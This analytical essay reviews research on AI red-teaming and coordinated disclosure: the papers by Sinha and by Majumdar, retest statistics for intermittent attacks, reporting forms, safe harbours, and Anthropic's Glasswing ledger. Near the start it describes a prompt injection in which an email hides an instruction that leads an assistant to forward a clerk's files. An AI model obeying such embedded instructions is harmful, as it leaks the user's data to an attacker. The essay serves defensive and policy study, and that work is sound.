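Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red-teaming is a specialised form of cybersecurity red-teaming, which has already adapted to the internet and cloud services. Their main reason is that attackers use whatever weakness is easiest to exploit, whether in the model or the software around it.

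If an AI assistant reads a permit clerk's email and can send replies, an attacker can send a message with a hidden instruction to forward the clerk's files. Testers who examine only the model will report that it sometimes obeys such instructions. Testers who examine only the software may find nothing wrong, because the assistant has permission to send email. A team that examines both can see that the software should ask the clerk before the assistant sends files to a stranger.

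Sinha and colleagues cite a literature review suggesting that the work of security and AI red teams rarely overlaps. None of its 69 papers on security red teams described an attack on an AI component, and none of its 99 papers on AI red teams described planning the test with the owner beforehand or scanning the surrounding software. The review covers published papers, though, so it may miss work that company teams never write about.

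The paper also criticises AI testers for neglecting the threat model. A clever jailbreak may do little harm if the attacker could have found the same instructions with a web search. In security testing, the owner and the testers settle such questions in advance in the rules of engagement, which can also promise legal protection and set a publication date.

Sinha and colleagues answer the objection that many AI flaws have no known repair by pointing out that security has such flaws too. In AI, researchers have known for over a decade that tiny deliberate changes to a picture can make an image classifier misidentify it, and they have made little progress in preventing this. In security, engineers have no general cure for Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors. The Border Gateway Protocol, which is used to route internet traffic between networks, is insecure by design but too widely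 used to replace. In such cases engineers block known attacks, make new ones harder and add other layers of defence. For the email assistant, this could mean accepting that the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions and limiting what it can do without the clerk's approval.

The reply is convincing about system design, but flaws that can't be fully repaired are common in AI, while Spectre is an exception in security. A 90-day disclosure deadline makes sense when a patch will probably be ready by then. If no patch is possible, publication may give attackers a method that keeps working, while secrecy leaves customers unaware of the danger. Sinha and colleagues suggest allowing more time and involving more of the affected parties. They also suggest treating an unpatchable weakness as a general class and tracking each version separately, so that a developer can record which versions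 it has blocked.

The paper opposes creating separate disclosure centres for AI. Sinha and two of the six co-authors work at the institute that houses the CERT Coordination Center, so they have some interest in keeping the work with current bodies. But a new centre would take years to earn the trust that companies already place in existing ones.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that red-teaming is an exercise in critical thinking that security specialists, and then AI companies, narrowed to a hunt for ways to break a finished product. They want it to begin when someone first proposes an AI system, by asking whether the problem needs AI, and to continue until the system is retired. They would include lawyers, managers and people who know the users, as well as technical staff.

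Amsterdam's Smart Check supports this view, because a search for ways to hack the model would not have revealed its bias. However, Majumdar and colleagues use the term "red-teaming" very broadly. If it covers every critical question about a project, a company can hold a few meetings and announce that it has red-teamed its product. They also give no example of an organisation that followed their whole plan and found more problems as a result.

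Both papers say that testers concentrate too much on the model and too little on the system around it, and both want AI testers to learn from security and to use coordinated disclosure. Majumdar and colleagues are less sure that security methods will transfer, because AI models behave unpredictably and their effects depend on the society around them. The papers differ mainly on whether red-teaming needs an adversary. Sinha and colleagues offer the better guide when someone wants to misuse a system, as with Fable 5, but their approach is less useful when a system harms people while working as its owner intended.

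### Retesting an attack that works 2% of the time

A tester can often recheck a software repair with one run. She enters the altered web address again to see whether another person's application still appears. Some software bugs are also intermittent, for instance when they depend on exact timing, but a language model routinely gives different answers to the same prompt.

Suppose an attack works in 2% of independent attempts and the developer has not repaired anything. The chance that n attempts all fail is 0.98^n. For a 95% chance of seeing the attack work at least once, the tester needs

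0.98^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) ≈ 148.3,

which means 149 runs. The number rises quickly for less reliable attacks:

| Success rate per attempt | Runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If an attack fails 149 times in a row after a repair, that shows only that its success rate is probably below 2%. If the repair had reduced the rate to 0.2%, there would be about a 74% chance that all 149 attempts failed. Testing ten variations of the attack to the same standard would take 1,490 attempts.

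Repeating an attack many times is practical for a chatbot that answers in seconds, but much less so for an agent that works for hours on each attempt. A developer therefore has to decide beforehand what attack success rate it can tolerate, which depends on how much harm one successful attack would do.

The same arithmetic can lead a company to dismiss a genuine report. Piao and colleagues found five policies that excluded AI flaws because nobody could reproduce them reliably. If an attack works 2% of the time, an employee who tries it five times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it work. Companies could instead ask people who report flaws how many attempts they made and how many worked, then run enough attempts to check that rate.

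The tester also has to know which version of the model she is testing, because a developer can change it without telling customers. According to *FLARE-AI*, most reporting systems ask only for the model's name. If an old attack stops working, the tester may not know whether the developer fixed the flaw or changed something unrelated. Majumdar and colleagues add that companies should check whether a fix creates new problems. Fable 5's new classifier, for example, blocked more harmless requests.

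### Reporting one flaw to many developers

The same attack often works on models from several companies. Sinha and colleagues describe a case in which researchers told OpenAI about a method for extracting a model's training data. OpenAI blocked the method, but Google later released models with the same weakness. Better coordination might have prevented this.

Majumdar and colleagues recount that in 2025 Longpre and a larger group proposed a standard report for AI flaws and centres that would pass each report to everyone affected. A company could subscribe to a tag with its model's name, and a government agency to a tag for a type of harm, such as cyberattacks.

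*FLARE-AI*, which Longpre also led, turned part of this into a working form in 2026. The team first compared 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three allowed anonymous reports. The new form has six required fields, and early answers determine which other questions appear, for example whether the flaw has already harmed someone. If the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. For other flaws, the reporter can send one report to several developers, databases and security agencies.

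OpenAI, Anthropic and Google staff advised on the design, and several organisations have promised to connect their systems to the form. In June 2026 the form was still an early demonstration, with no evidence yet that it leads to faster repairs. It should save people who file reports a lot of duplicated work, but recipients can still ignore the reports.

### Legal protection for testers

Researchers who attack a system without an invitation can be sued even if they want to help. In the United States, companies can sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for using a computer without authorisation, and under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act for bypassing technical protections on copyrighted work. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but that policy does not prevent civil lawsuits. It may not cover all AI research either, according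 to Ilona Cohen of HackerOne (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). For example, someone testing whether a chatbot gives racist answers is not looking for a security flaw in the usual sense.

Longpre and colleagues reported in 2024 that the terms of service of leading AI companies prohibited much of this work. They knew of researchers who had lost their accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. One was an artist investigating whether Midjourney's image generator copied existing work. Their evidence comes from their own and colleagues' experience, so it cannot show how common suspensions were or how many people decided not to start.

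Researchers have asked AI companies for two promises, called safe harbours. Under the legal one, a company would not sue researchers who followed its disclosure rules. Under the technical one, it would try not to suspend their accounts, and would offer an appeal if it did. Someone other than the company should have a say in what counts as good faith, because a company could otherwise withdraw protection from anyone who embarrassed it. Universities or non-profits could vouch for the people they send, to help developers tell researchers from criminals.

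OpenAI extended its legal safe harbour to some academic safety research after seeing a draft of the proposal. By 2025, according to Piao and colleagues, 67% of the 48 disclosure policies that mentioned AI had some kind of safe harbour clause, compared with 18% of the others. A clause may cover only traditional security flaws, so these figures don't show that AI researchers are well protected. In January 2026 HackerOne introduced a safe harbour specifically for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if somebody else does. Anthropic's vetting of security professionals resembles the technical safe harbour, except that Anthropic decides who qualifies.

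State lawmakers have done less. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten measures on frontier AI, four of which had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The measures neither make researchers liable nor give them a safe harbour. Disclose.io, which campaigns for researchers, worries that developers with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks will refuse more requests from legitimate testers. It acknowledges that this is an inference, and that the laws concern disasters far larger than anything an authorised test would cause. Connecticut's law comes closest to a solution because it defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation, which excludes authorised tests, but it doesn't forbid developers to block those tests.

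### Security's own repair backlog

Security testing has a long history, but getting flaws repaired is still a problem. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models so they can find flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects and tracks those flaws in a public ledger.

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck reviewed the ledger as it stood on 2 November. Anthropic counted 37,966 findings in total but had listed only 7,349 of them individually. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives Garrity's breakdown:

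| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |

Of the 5,083 findings that Anthropic had reported or marked fixed, only 217 (4.3%) were marked fixed. The share of the full total of 37,966 would be even lower, but that total includes thousands of possible flaws that maintainers have never heard about and so had little chance to fix.

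The 4.3% probably still makes the project look worse than it is. Anthropic had added over 60% of the ledger's entries since early September, so maintainers had little time to fix them. Garrity traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco also repair flaws in their own products without appearing in the ledger. But the recent additions can't explain how slowly the number of fixes grew. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that about 2,300 entries were already open in September, and the number marked fixed rose by only 15 in the next two months.

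A shortage of people is a more likely cause. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws but that its staff had reviewed only about 6,000. Its new service lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves, which moves much of the checking to people who are often already busy. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine were still undecided. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its findings are genuine. Stenberg's results come from one project and cannot disprove that average, but they are a good reason to ask how Anthropic calculates it.

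Garrity found evidence that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws. He takes this as a sign that the findings matter less than Anthropic suggested, but it could also be because maintainers repaired the worst flaws in time.

A critic can at least use the ledger to count the open cases and question the company's figures, whereas the Belfer Center's researchers had to search company statements for signs that AI models had been fixed.
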